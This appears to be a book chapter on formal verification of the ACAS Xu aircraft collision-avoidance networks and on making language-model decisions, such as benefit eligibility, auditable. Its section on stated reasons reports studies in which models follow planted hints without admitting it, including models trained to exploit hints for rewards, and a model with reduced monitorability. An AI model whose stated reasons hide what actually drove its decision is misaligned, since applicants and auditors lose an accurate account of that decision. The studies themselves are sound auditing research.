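Once a second, ACAS Xu compares the course of its own aircraft with that of another, called the *intruder*. It then gives one of five instructions: do nothing, turn weakly left or right (1.5° a second), or turn strongly left or right (3° a second).

The original design is a lookup table. Its designers divided all possible encounters into 120 million situations and calculated a score for each instruction in each situation. The table takes up more than 2 GB, even after they shrank it by a factor of 180. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, that is too much for the computers already certified for aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

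On such aircraft, the memory limit excludes the table. Julian and colleagues first tried to replace it with a decision tree, but trees of up to 100 MB gave a different instruction from the table's in more than 6% of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 MB.

The best and second-best instructions often have nearly the same score, so a small error can change which one ranks first. With ordinary training, the network's scores were close to the table's, but it gave the same turn instruction only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily if they could change the ranking, which raised the figure to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, apparently because it smooths out the jumps between table entries. But 6–10% of its turn instructions still differ from the table's, so it is a new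 design and needs its own safety evidence.

To make the calculation faster, the developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, which take up less than 3 MB together. The system chooses among them according to the previous instruction (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft will be at the same altitude (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five inputs:

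| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | Feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | Radians |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | Radians |
| v_own | Speed of the aircraft | Feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | Feet per second |

The outputs are five scores, one for each instruction, and the lowest is the best.

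### Two properties written as inequalities

Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network's inputs vary continuously, so it could give bad advice for inputs that fall between those tested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to check every point in a range of inputs. They wrote ten properties and built a program, also called Reluplex, to prove or refute them.

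Property 3 concerns an intruder that is almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that case, "do nothing" must not have the best score:

> 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
>
> ⇒ at least one turn has a lower score than "do nothing"

Property 8 concerns an intruder behind the aircraft and to its right, flying in roughly the same direction, when the two will not be at the same altitude for 100 seconds. If the previous instruction was a weak left turn, the network must either continue it or do nothing:

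> 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200
>
> ⇒ "weak left" or "do nothing" has the lowest score

### How the solver works

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. For Property 3, a counterexample must meet all the conditions on the first line, and "do nothing" must have the lowest score. If Reluplex shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

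The hidden units make the problem difficult. Each one calculates a weighted sum, passes it on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on 0. If we knew which of the 300 sums were positive, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the standard *simplex* algorithm could solve quickly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

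Reluplex avoids most of the combinations by starting with values that don't fit together and repairing them. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how:

> h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the solver has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5.

1. It sets everything to 0, so y is too small.
2. It raises y to 0.5, but now y does not equal h₁ + h₂.
3. It raises h₁ to 0.5, but now h₁ does not equal max(0, x), because x is still 0.
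4. It raises x to 0.5. Now −x is negative, so h₂ is correctly 0, and everything fits.

If a y of 0.5 or more had been a violation, x = 0.5 would be the counterexample.

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit can reach 1, so a simple estimate only shows that y is at most 2. The solver therefore *splits* the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x. If x is negative, then h₁ is 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

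In this example, a single split settles both units. Reluplex splits on a unit only after trying to repair it five times, and in the larger networks Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

### What Reluplex found

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time for the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "do nothing" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
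| 2. In similar conditions, "do nothing" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The right instruction in four particular regions | 1 each | All proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. No strong turns if the aircraft are far apart vertically | 1 | No answer | |
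| 8. Weak left or nothing, as above | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The best of the general-purpose solvers tested answered three of eight simpler questions, with four hours allowed for each, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

The counterexample to Property 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown the same fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

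By contrast, the researchers later judged the failures of Property 2 acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous instruction, so after a turn they may prefer another turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers may well be right, but a test is weaker when the developer can excuse a failure after seeing the result instead of having to justify the property beforehand.

### Near collisions that the properties miss

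Property 3 holds for every network tested, but it describes encounters in which a turn comes too late. The two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude and 1,800 feet apart, they will be within 500 feet of each other in about two-thirds of a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 12 feet sideways.

Property 5 requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, but it covers only aircraft that are 250 to 400 feet apart at the same altitude. Aircraft less than 500 feet apart are already in a near mid-air collision. Proofs of such properties can rule out some badly trained networks, but they are little evidence that a network prevents collisions.

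A property derived from the hazard itself would be:

> at every moment: the aircraft are at least 500 feet apart horizontally, or they are not at the same altitude

This is a formal safety property, but it describes a whole flight. Whether it holds depends on how the aircraft moves after each instruction and what the next network advises a second later. Engineers call such a system *closed-loop* because each output affects the next input.

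Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the closed-loop property. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Their method works backwards from the near collisions:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small groups by position, speed and heading. The first attempt had about 1.27 million groups.
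2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier situations to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. Keep only those in which the networks would have given the instruction that led to the near collision.
4. Repeat the last two steps. If no earlier situations remain, that group cannot occur. If the path leads back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system first becomes active, it is a complete route to a near collision.

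The search usually found a route in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed these encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close.

In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this. In another, more worrying encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

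In a third case, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder was directly behind, where the angle giving its direction jumps from −π to π although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause. A property requiring the same advice at −π and π could have revealed the inconsistency, but none of the ten properties compares the advice at those angles.

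### How serious are the failures?

The failures are rare among randomly chosen encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations and found about 17 near collisions per batch, or roughly 1 in 88,000, when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When one was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, they found about one near collision in every 14 batches. The simulations drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, so these rates are not estimates of the risk in real traffic.

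The simulations also missed the more surprising cases. In 150 million simulated same-altitude encounters, every near collision involved an aircraft flying at less than about 450 feet per second, but the backward search found one at almost 882 feet per second.

Developers usually judge a collision avoidance system by comparing how many near collisions occur in simulation with and without it. A system can do well on this measure and still cause near collisions that would not have happened without it, such as the one in which it turned the aircraft back. Average accuracy had the same weakness when used to judge the pneumonia models.

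It is less clear that the neural networks cause the failures, because Bak and Tran report no comparison with the original table, which might fail in some of the same encounters. Their results also concern an early prototype, so they don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Few drones could fly in this range, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, close to the speed of sound. The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, so the original networks might still fail on inputs between the rounded values.

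### Rounding errors can invalidate a proof

Most verification programs analyze a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round after each step, and different software may round differently.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can make a proof false. They worked with networks that classify small images, not with ACAS Xu. The verifier's task was to prove that no slight change to an image could alter a network's answer. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove this, and found the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer. They then made random changes of up to two ten-millionths of the brightness range. For some images, the accumulated rounding error changed the answer, even though the verifier had ruled this out. They found such images for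 each of the five ways of running the network that they tried.

An aircraft would rarely encounter such an input by accident, because these inputs lie extremely close to the boundary between two answers. But covering rare inputs is the main advantage of a proof over testing, and an attacker could search for them. Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier must either model the rounding exactly or allow for the largest error it could cause. Another option is to avoid the problem by using a network that calculates with a limited set of values.

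Reluplex has this weakness too. It checks the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps of one kind and corrects its calculations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Which system does the proof describe?

Property 3 describes a single network that calculates exactly and gives one instruction, but a regulator has to approve an aircraft with sensors, 45 networks, a particular computer and perhaps a remote pilot. So a developer who presents the proof also has to show how the property contributes to the safety of the whole system.

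The properties would have been easier to connect to safety if Katz and colleagues had started from the hazard, a collision. They instead chose properties that would rule out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advice, and strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically. These are reasonable expectations of the networks, but none states that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues recognised this and suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of when ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, prevents collisions.

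A developer can narrow the gap between the proof and the aircraft by including more of the aircraft in the proof, as Bak and Tran did with its movement, or by changing the aircraft to match the proof. Bak and Tran suggest that the real system could round its inputs as their analysis does. It would then behave like a very large lookup table that calculates each entry when needed, and a computer could check every entry. They expect this rounding to reduce performance slightly. The method would work for a network of any size or design, so the choice of model would depend less on what a solver can handle.

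Even then, the proof would depend on its assumptions about flight. It would not hold if an intruder turned, an instruction was delayed or a sensor was faulty, so the aircraft may still need an independent safety channel, like the light curtain around the robot.

### Larger networks and cameras

Programs like Reluplex are *complete* verifiers, which in principle always find either a proof or a counterexample. *Incomplete* verifiers can handle larger networks because they use rougher estimates, but they sometimes give no answer. In the small example, the rough estimate that y is at most 2 is true but doesn't settle whether y can exceed 1.

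Researchers are still extending these methods to other types of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. It cites the earlier success with ACAS Xu as evidence that the approach has potential for real networks, though each ACAS Xu network has only 300 hidden units.

Properties that compare two inputs are even harder to prove, because the solver needs two copies of the network. Katz and colleagues could prove only for small networks that a slight change to any input never alters the output much. For an ACAS Xu network, they could prove the more limited property that small changes to one particular input don't alter the advice.

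With camera images, the developer again faces the difficulty of specifying perception. "The intruder is straight ahead" is a short inequality when one of the inputs is its direction, but nobody can write one over pixels that covers every picture of an aircraft straight ahead. Researchers usually prove a more modest property of one image x:

> for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most δ: the network gives x′ and x the same class

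This can show that slight noise won't change the network's answer, but not that the answer is right or that the network will recognise the same aircraft from another angle.

The rounding method doesn't solve this problem either. Five inputs with 100 possible values each have 10 billion combinations, which a search can feasibly cover if it can skip most of them. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, which have 2³⁰⁷² combinations even if each input has only two possible values.

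A developer could instead split the task, as in the knee X-ray system, with one network to estimate the intruder's position and a second to choose the turn. Exact properties could be proved of the second network, as they were for ACAS Xu. The first network's accuracy would still have to be estimated statistically, and an error in its output could lead the second to choose a turn that suits the estimated position but not the real one.

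### What aviation regulators ask for

European and American regulators are developing criteria for AI in aircraft, but most of the documents are drafts or guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) summarises its approach in a paper for a September 2026 conference. EASA (2026) wants evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", the conditions the developer designed it for. This evidence includes robustness tests, checks on the training data, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system.

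In these terms, Property 3 could be evidence about a network, but the developer would still have to link it to the risk of collision. The speed range in Bak and Tran's proof could become part of the operational domain, although that range would exclude most drones.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also starts from the complete system. According to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, regulations already require aircraft equipment to do its job without introducing an unacceptable hazard. The roadmap separates *learned* AI, which is static, from *learning* AI, which adapts during operation, and calls for different ways of establishing the safety of each. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that learning AI may become less safe after approval as it adapts.

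A proof, like a test result, applies only to the version of the network examined. If the network changed at all in flight, someone would have to prove the property again, and proving some of the ten properties took between 5 and 50 hours.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing and checking aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The main documents differ in their status and in the methods they cover:

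| Document | Status | Methods covered | Methods left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, published March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works under their oversight | Reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025, still a proposal in EASA's September 2026 paper | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Reinforcement learning, and knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI |
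| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, published for comment June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems with little or no human intervention | None of the techniques EASA had planned to cover |
| FAA roadmap | Published August 2024, a plan and not a regulation | Learned AI, in the part on aircraft certification | Learning AI, which needs separate methods |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, opened for comment August 2025 | Machine learning | Symbolic AI, judging by its title |

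A *supervised learning* model learns from examples with known answers. *Unsupervised learning* finds patterns in data that has no such answers, and *reinforcement learning* uses trial and error guided by rewards. *Symbolic AI* draws conclusions by applying explicit rules. The list of methods left out of the rule proposal comes from Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, which describes the proposal as the first step in a longer rulemaking process.

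The joint standard is behind schedule or close to it. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the publication target, while the web page for EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026. A developer should check whether the final version is out before relying on the 2025 draft. It is unclear from the title whether the standard covers reinforcement learning or models that adapt in flight.

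The ACAS Xu networks would fit the rule proposal's scope because they learned from the table's scores through supervised learning. A network of the same size trained by trial and error, or reinforcement learning, would not fit, even if its developers froze it before the first flight. Reluplex could check either one, because it examines only the finished network. Leaving out reinforcement learning may still make sense while regulators work out how to assess the training process, but it is a different restriction from excluding models that learn in flight.

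Frozen networks like those of ACAS Xu are deterministic, although the working group's page also describes AI as "fundamentally non-deterministic", unlike other aircraft software.

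## Language models in auditable decisions: stated reasons and repeatable outputs

The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input, but many regulated decisions start from letters, forms and reports, which language models, unlike scorecards, can read. American bank guidance doesn't cover generative AI, and the European draft for drug manufacturing would bar language models from critical work. An organisation that uses a language model for regulated decisions may have to make those decisions auditable.

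*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025), which tests AI agents on eligibility for public benefits, contains a simplified set of rules that will serve as an example. To join a programme called Train & Earn, an applicant must:

- not be working
- be registered for selective service, the American register for a possible military draft, if he is a man who has to register
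- be homeless or a runaway, be or have been in foster care, or live in a household that gets food assistance

Suppose a young woman applies. Her file contains a letter confirming she used to be in foster care, and an email where she mentions helping in her aunt's shop on Saturdays. A caseworker has added a note saying she probably doesn't qualify. She meets the last two conditions, so the decision depends on whether helping in the shop counts as work. The office gives the file to a language model, which refuses her application.

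An auditor would want the same file to produce the same decision again, and the office to know exactly which version of the model it used. The auditor would also want the record to contain enough to reconstruct the decision, and the reasons the office gave for the refusal to be the ones that caused it.

### Why the same file can get two answers

A language model computes a score z for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. A setting called the temperature, T, determines how the scores become probabilities:

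> probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Lowering the temperature gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring token. In practice, output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, where the model always picks that token and its output should therefore be deterministic.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*, and its software chooses an order of addition that suits the size of the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores when the server is busier. If the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied,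 this can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

The applicant's result can depend on how many other people are using the server at the same moment, because the server processes her file in a batch with theirs. The server is still deterministic in the sense that the same whole batch always produces the same results.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

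These answers were about 1,000 tokens long, and a bare yes or no has far fewer chances to diverge. But many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is especially severe in these models, because a rounding difference early in the output can change the reasoning that follows. Changing the number or version of the graphics processors (GPUs) running the model also changed its answers.

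Clear cases are probably fairly safe from this kind of variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it has a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A file containing a full-time employment contract should get the same answer every time, but the file about the aunt's shop might not. Borderline cases are also the ones people are most likely to dispute. An auditor who replays a random sample will mostly see clear cases, so it would be better to add extra borderline files.

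### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant software so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the company had made little effort to speed up the new software.

This removes only one source of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes that source from the deliberate randomness of sampling, which an office can replay by recording the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. With a recorded seed and software whose results don't depend on batch size, even a model at a higher temperature can repeat its output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explores a different approach: training the model to leave a wider gap between the scores of its best tokens, which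 can make swaps rarer but can't rule them out.

Most of these methods require control of the server, which a customer of a hosted model doesn't have. The customer may not even control the temperature. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at the provider's default temperature because the model did not accept a temperature setting. An office that needs exact replay therefore has a strong reason to prefer an open-weight model, whose parameters it can download and keep.

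A good record of a run is not hard to design. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of an insurance market with more than 262,000 model-backed decision points, lists the exact snapshot of its model, the temperature, the seed of the server software and what happens when a request fails. The last item matters because some systems switch to a backup when the main model doesn't respond, and an auditor could then be examining the wrong one. Besides the input, output, time and model version that any decision log needs, the benefits office should record at least:

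- the exact instructions to the model
- the model's settings, including the seed
- the versions of the software and hardware
- any later change to the decision

Without exact replay, the record still shows what the model produced at the time, but it is much less useful for finding out why. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the caseworker's note affected the decision, and runs the file 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the model approves the applicant 10 times with the note and 14 times without it, the difference could easily be chance. With a repeatable model, one run with the note and one without it would show whether removing the note changes that decision.

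### The same facts in different words

Determinism only concerns identical files. A model could approve the applicant whenever her email is in polished English and refuse her whenever it contains spelling mistakes, and still be perfectly repeatable. The property that excludes this is much more demanding:

> for all files x, x′ that state the same facts: decision(x) = decision(x′)

Testing this requires checking that the two files state the same facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) compares the remedies that AI systems give when the same complaints are written in 36 versions. Two language models that are not among the systems being tested, and that don't see the decisions, compare each rewrite with the original. They list every difference, such as in amounts, dates or certainty, and rate whether it could reasonably change the remedy. A separate check compares the dollar amounts and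 years exactly. These checks matter because a rewrite that turns "they charged me twice" into "I think they charged me twice" has weakened the evidence, and a different decision might be right.

A model that refuses everyone would pass any stability test, so a tester also has to change the facts and check whether the decision changes accordingly. The same study includes edits that strengthen or weaken a complaint. *InsClaimBench* (2026) similarly makes controlled changes to the facts of insurance claims, and the payout should change to match.

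### Do the stated reasons match the cause?

Suppose the model writes that the applicant doesn't qualify because she works on Saturdays. The actual cause may have been the caseworker's note. Many models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and it would be very convenient if an auditor could simply read it. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
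2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, for example a suggestion from the user.
3. They select the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. They count how often its reasoning admits that the hint played a part.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models admit using hints, with six types of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training had led a model to exploit hints to earn rewards, it admitted this less than 2% of the time.

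Those models are now old. Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the choice of model makes a big difference. The average was 53.9% for hints in which the user suggests an answer, the type most similar to the caseworker's note. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Some of the switches may also have been ordinary variation rather than an effect of the hint.

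The applicant will normally see only the final answer, which discloses less than the reasoning text. Using a keyword search, Young found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their answers.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested the final answers of newer models. They asked each model to end with a line naming any information it had relied on. They then asked the question four more times without the user's suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer at most once in those four runs, and as non-influential if it gave that answer at least three times. The test also detects models that credit a suggestion they didn't need.

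| Model | Influential suggestions it named | Non-influential suggestions it wrongly named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

GPT-5 mini named the most influential suggestions, but it named the others almost as often, so its statements do little to distinguish between them. None of the 11 leading models in the study averaged more than 66% across the two kinds of case, compared with 50% for random guessing.

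The questions were about general knowledge, not benefit claims, and wrong suggestions influenced the models in only 3.1–11.8% of questions about common misconceptions and less often in trivia. But if misleading notes swayed a model in 5% of 1,000 files, and their influence appeared in its stated reasons in a tenth of those cases, the office would make 45 decisions without a record of that influence.

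Training can help if it targets the final statement. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, it did so fairly accurately there, but its final answers remained no better than chance at this. Training the final statement directly raised its score from 49% to 86%. The model was still wrong in about one in six responses across several kinds of information, and the researchers advise high-stakes users to also rerun the model without each piece of information.

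A newer model's reasoning isn't necessarily more revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) says that the model's "monitorability", roughly how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another kind of test removes steps from the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks but 24% on medical questions. When the figure is low, the written reasoning is poor evidence of how the model decided. That doesn't prove the reasoning is false, because a model may not need any steps to answer an easy question.

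An auditor can often learn more by removing part of the input and rerunning the model than from anything the model writes. If removing the caseworker's note consistently turns the refusal into an approval, the note was a cause, whatever reason the model gave. But as with the credit models, removing one cause changes nothing if another would have been enough. Ten documents can be removed in 1,023 combinations, and each combination would need many runs if the model isn't repeatable.

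### Letting the model decide

In the simplest design, the model receives the file and the rules and makes the decision. This design guarantees none of the four properties, so the office has to supply them all through its choice of server, its records and its tests.

*InsClaimBench* shows how accurate this design currently is on one task. It contains 3,780 motor, property and health insurance cases built from real claim materials. The models it tested made the right payout decision in 74–80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48–73%.

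A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, can partly check stated reasons. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses one to test whether explanations of public-benefit decisions fit the rules. The test can expose a reason that the law doesn't allow, but it can't detect that a lawful reason wasn't the real one, for example if the explanation cited the Saturday job but the note caused the decision.

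### Letting the model find the facts

In the second design, the model only answers factual questions about the file, and an ordinary program applies a written rule:

> eligible ⇔ not working
> and (registered, or does not have to register)
> and (homeless or runaway, or foster care, or food assistance)

The same six facts now always produce the same decision. If the program refuses the applicant because "working" is true, that is certainly the reason at this stage. The caseworker's opinion can no longer affect the decision directly.

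But it can still affect the model's answer to the question "Is she working?" Errors and hidden influences shift to the step where the model reads the documents. They are easier to look for there because each answer concerns one fact.

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes several useful precautions:

- Each set of rules has start and end dates, so the program applies those in force at the time.
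- The model sees the documentation and the relevant rule but not administrative details such as the catalogue version.
- If the rule or the model's assessment isn't reliably available, the result is "not evaluable".
- The record keeps the model's raw verdict beside the final result, so an auditor can see which stage went wrong.

The system also requires verbatim quotations as evidence. With a quotation, a caseworker can find the sentence about the aunt's shop in seconds and confirm that it exists, but still has to judge whether it describes work.

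*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which two AI agents independently extract the facts before a solver applies criminal law to them. Disagreement between the agents is a good reason to involve a person, but agreement is weaker evidence that the facts are correct, because similar models may misread a document in the same way.

Deciding a complicated claim correctly also requires very high accuracy on each judgement. *InsClaimBench* has about 23 rule judgements per case. If a model got each one right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 23 right in only 79% of cases. To get all 23 right in 99% of cases, it could make at most about one error in 2,300 judgements. This is pessimistic, since many mistakes wouldn't change the payout.

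### Letting the model draft the rules

The third design uses the language model before any claim arrives. The model turns the law into formal rules, people check and approve them, and a solver applies them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) requires the model to link every rule it drafts to the clause that authorises it, so an auditor can trace a decision back to the legislation. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) applies a similar approach to health insurance and needs no language model when a decision is made. Batch sizes, seeds and vendors' updates then no longer affect the decision, although someone still has to enter the facts.

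The danger is a mistake in the rules. Suppose the model drafts the second condition as "registered" and leaves out the exception for people who don't have to register. The solver will wrongly refuse the young woman every time, even though the decision is repeatable and documented, and the stated reason, her failure to register, is the one the solver actually used.

*LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) gives some idea of how often drafts fail. It tested how well models turn written requirements for strings of text into formal checkers. In one setting, the two better models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, produced valid code more than 85% of the time and scored more than 75% on tests of what the code did. Newer models are probably better, but benefit law may be harder than these requirements, so the approval stage has to be a real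 check.

A solver can make that check easier. The study used one to determine whether a draft was equivalent to a correct version. A benefits office has no correct version, but it could obtain two independent drafts and use the solver to find an applicant the drafts would treat differently. Six yes-or-no facts give 64 possible combinations. The faulty and correct rules disagree on seven of them, all involving people who haven't registered and don't have to. A lawyer who saw one such case would spot the mistake immediately. As with the two agents, this method fails if both drafts contain the same error.

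A less reliable method is to keep redrafting until the result looks right. In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), which analyses violations of financial law, the system regenerates or adjusts its formulas until the solver finds the expected violation. The first version to find it may do so for the wrong reason. Before approving such rules, an office should test them on cases not used in drafting, including some with no violation.

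A language model can apply the formal rules instead of a solver. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared the two on legal texts, and for several models, the language model's own reasoning over the formal version was the most accurate method. But that reasoning also departed from what the formulas strictly implied, possibly because the model fills gaps in the rules with common sense, such as the knowledge that women don't have to register. That would help this applicant, but the approved rule would no longer decide her case.

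| | Model decides | Model finds facts, written rules decide | Model drafts rules, people approve, solver applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Only with a suitable server | From the facts onwards | From the facts onwards |
| Fixed version | Depends on who controls the model | Yes for the rules, but the model is a separate question | Yes, once people have approved the rules |
| Enough to reconstruct the decision | Files, settings and software | Facts and rules, plus the model's record to check the facts | Facts and rules |
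| Stated reasons match the cause | Needs testing | Yes for the rules, but not for the model's reading | Yes for the rules |
| Where errors concentrate | Anywhere | Reading the documents | Drafting, approving and entering facts |

The accuracy figures above come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which design makes the fewest mistakes. A fair comparison would run all three designs on the same files.

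### The case for quantitative models

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, want language models out of the decision itself. They argue that regulators of banks, insurers and medical devices already require four properties:

- **Fidelity:** the model's source material contains the information needed to answer the question.
- **Reproducibility:** the same input, configuration and version give the same output.
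- **Lineage:** someone can trace every output to the records behind it.
- **Calibration:** the stated uncertainty is accurate, and the model declines to answer when it has too little evidence.

In their view, language models lack these properties because of how they work, so making the models larger won't help. They propose "large quantitative models", which would learn directly from an organisation's numerical records and keep an explicit, inspectable structure. A language model would only translate users' questions and describe the results.

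Their argument about fidelity is mathematical. A written description of data leaves things out, and no model can recover them from the description alone. If η is the number of bits of information about the answer that the description omits, and m is the number of possible answers, then:

> chance of error ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

Suppose a report says that an insurer's losses "rose sharply", and the exact figure is equally likely to be any of 1,024 values. The report omits 10 bits of information, so a model that has only the report must get the figure wrong at least 90% of the time. The formula behind this bound cannot be used for yes-or-no questions such as eligibility, because its denominator is then zero. A related inequality still shows that some error is unavoidable when relevant information is missing.

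This is a good argument against estimating an insurer's reserves from its annual reports. It is much weaker for the benefit claim, where the letter and email are the original evidence rather than summaries of a table. An organisation can also put its actual figures in the language model's input. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that large datasets don't fit, that the model still learned its habits from prose, and that the other three properties remain unsolved. The first reply doesn't apply to a single claim with a few documents.

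The claim about reproducibility seems too strong, since 1,000 identical answers show that the right software can make outputs repeatable. Lineage is a more serious problem, because an auditor can list the records behind a calculated average but not the training texts that led a model to treat Saturday help as work.

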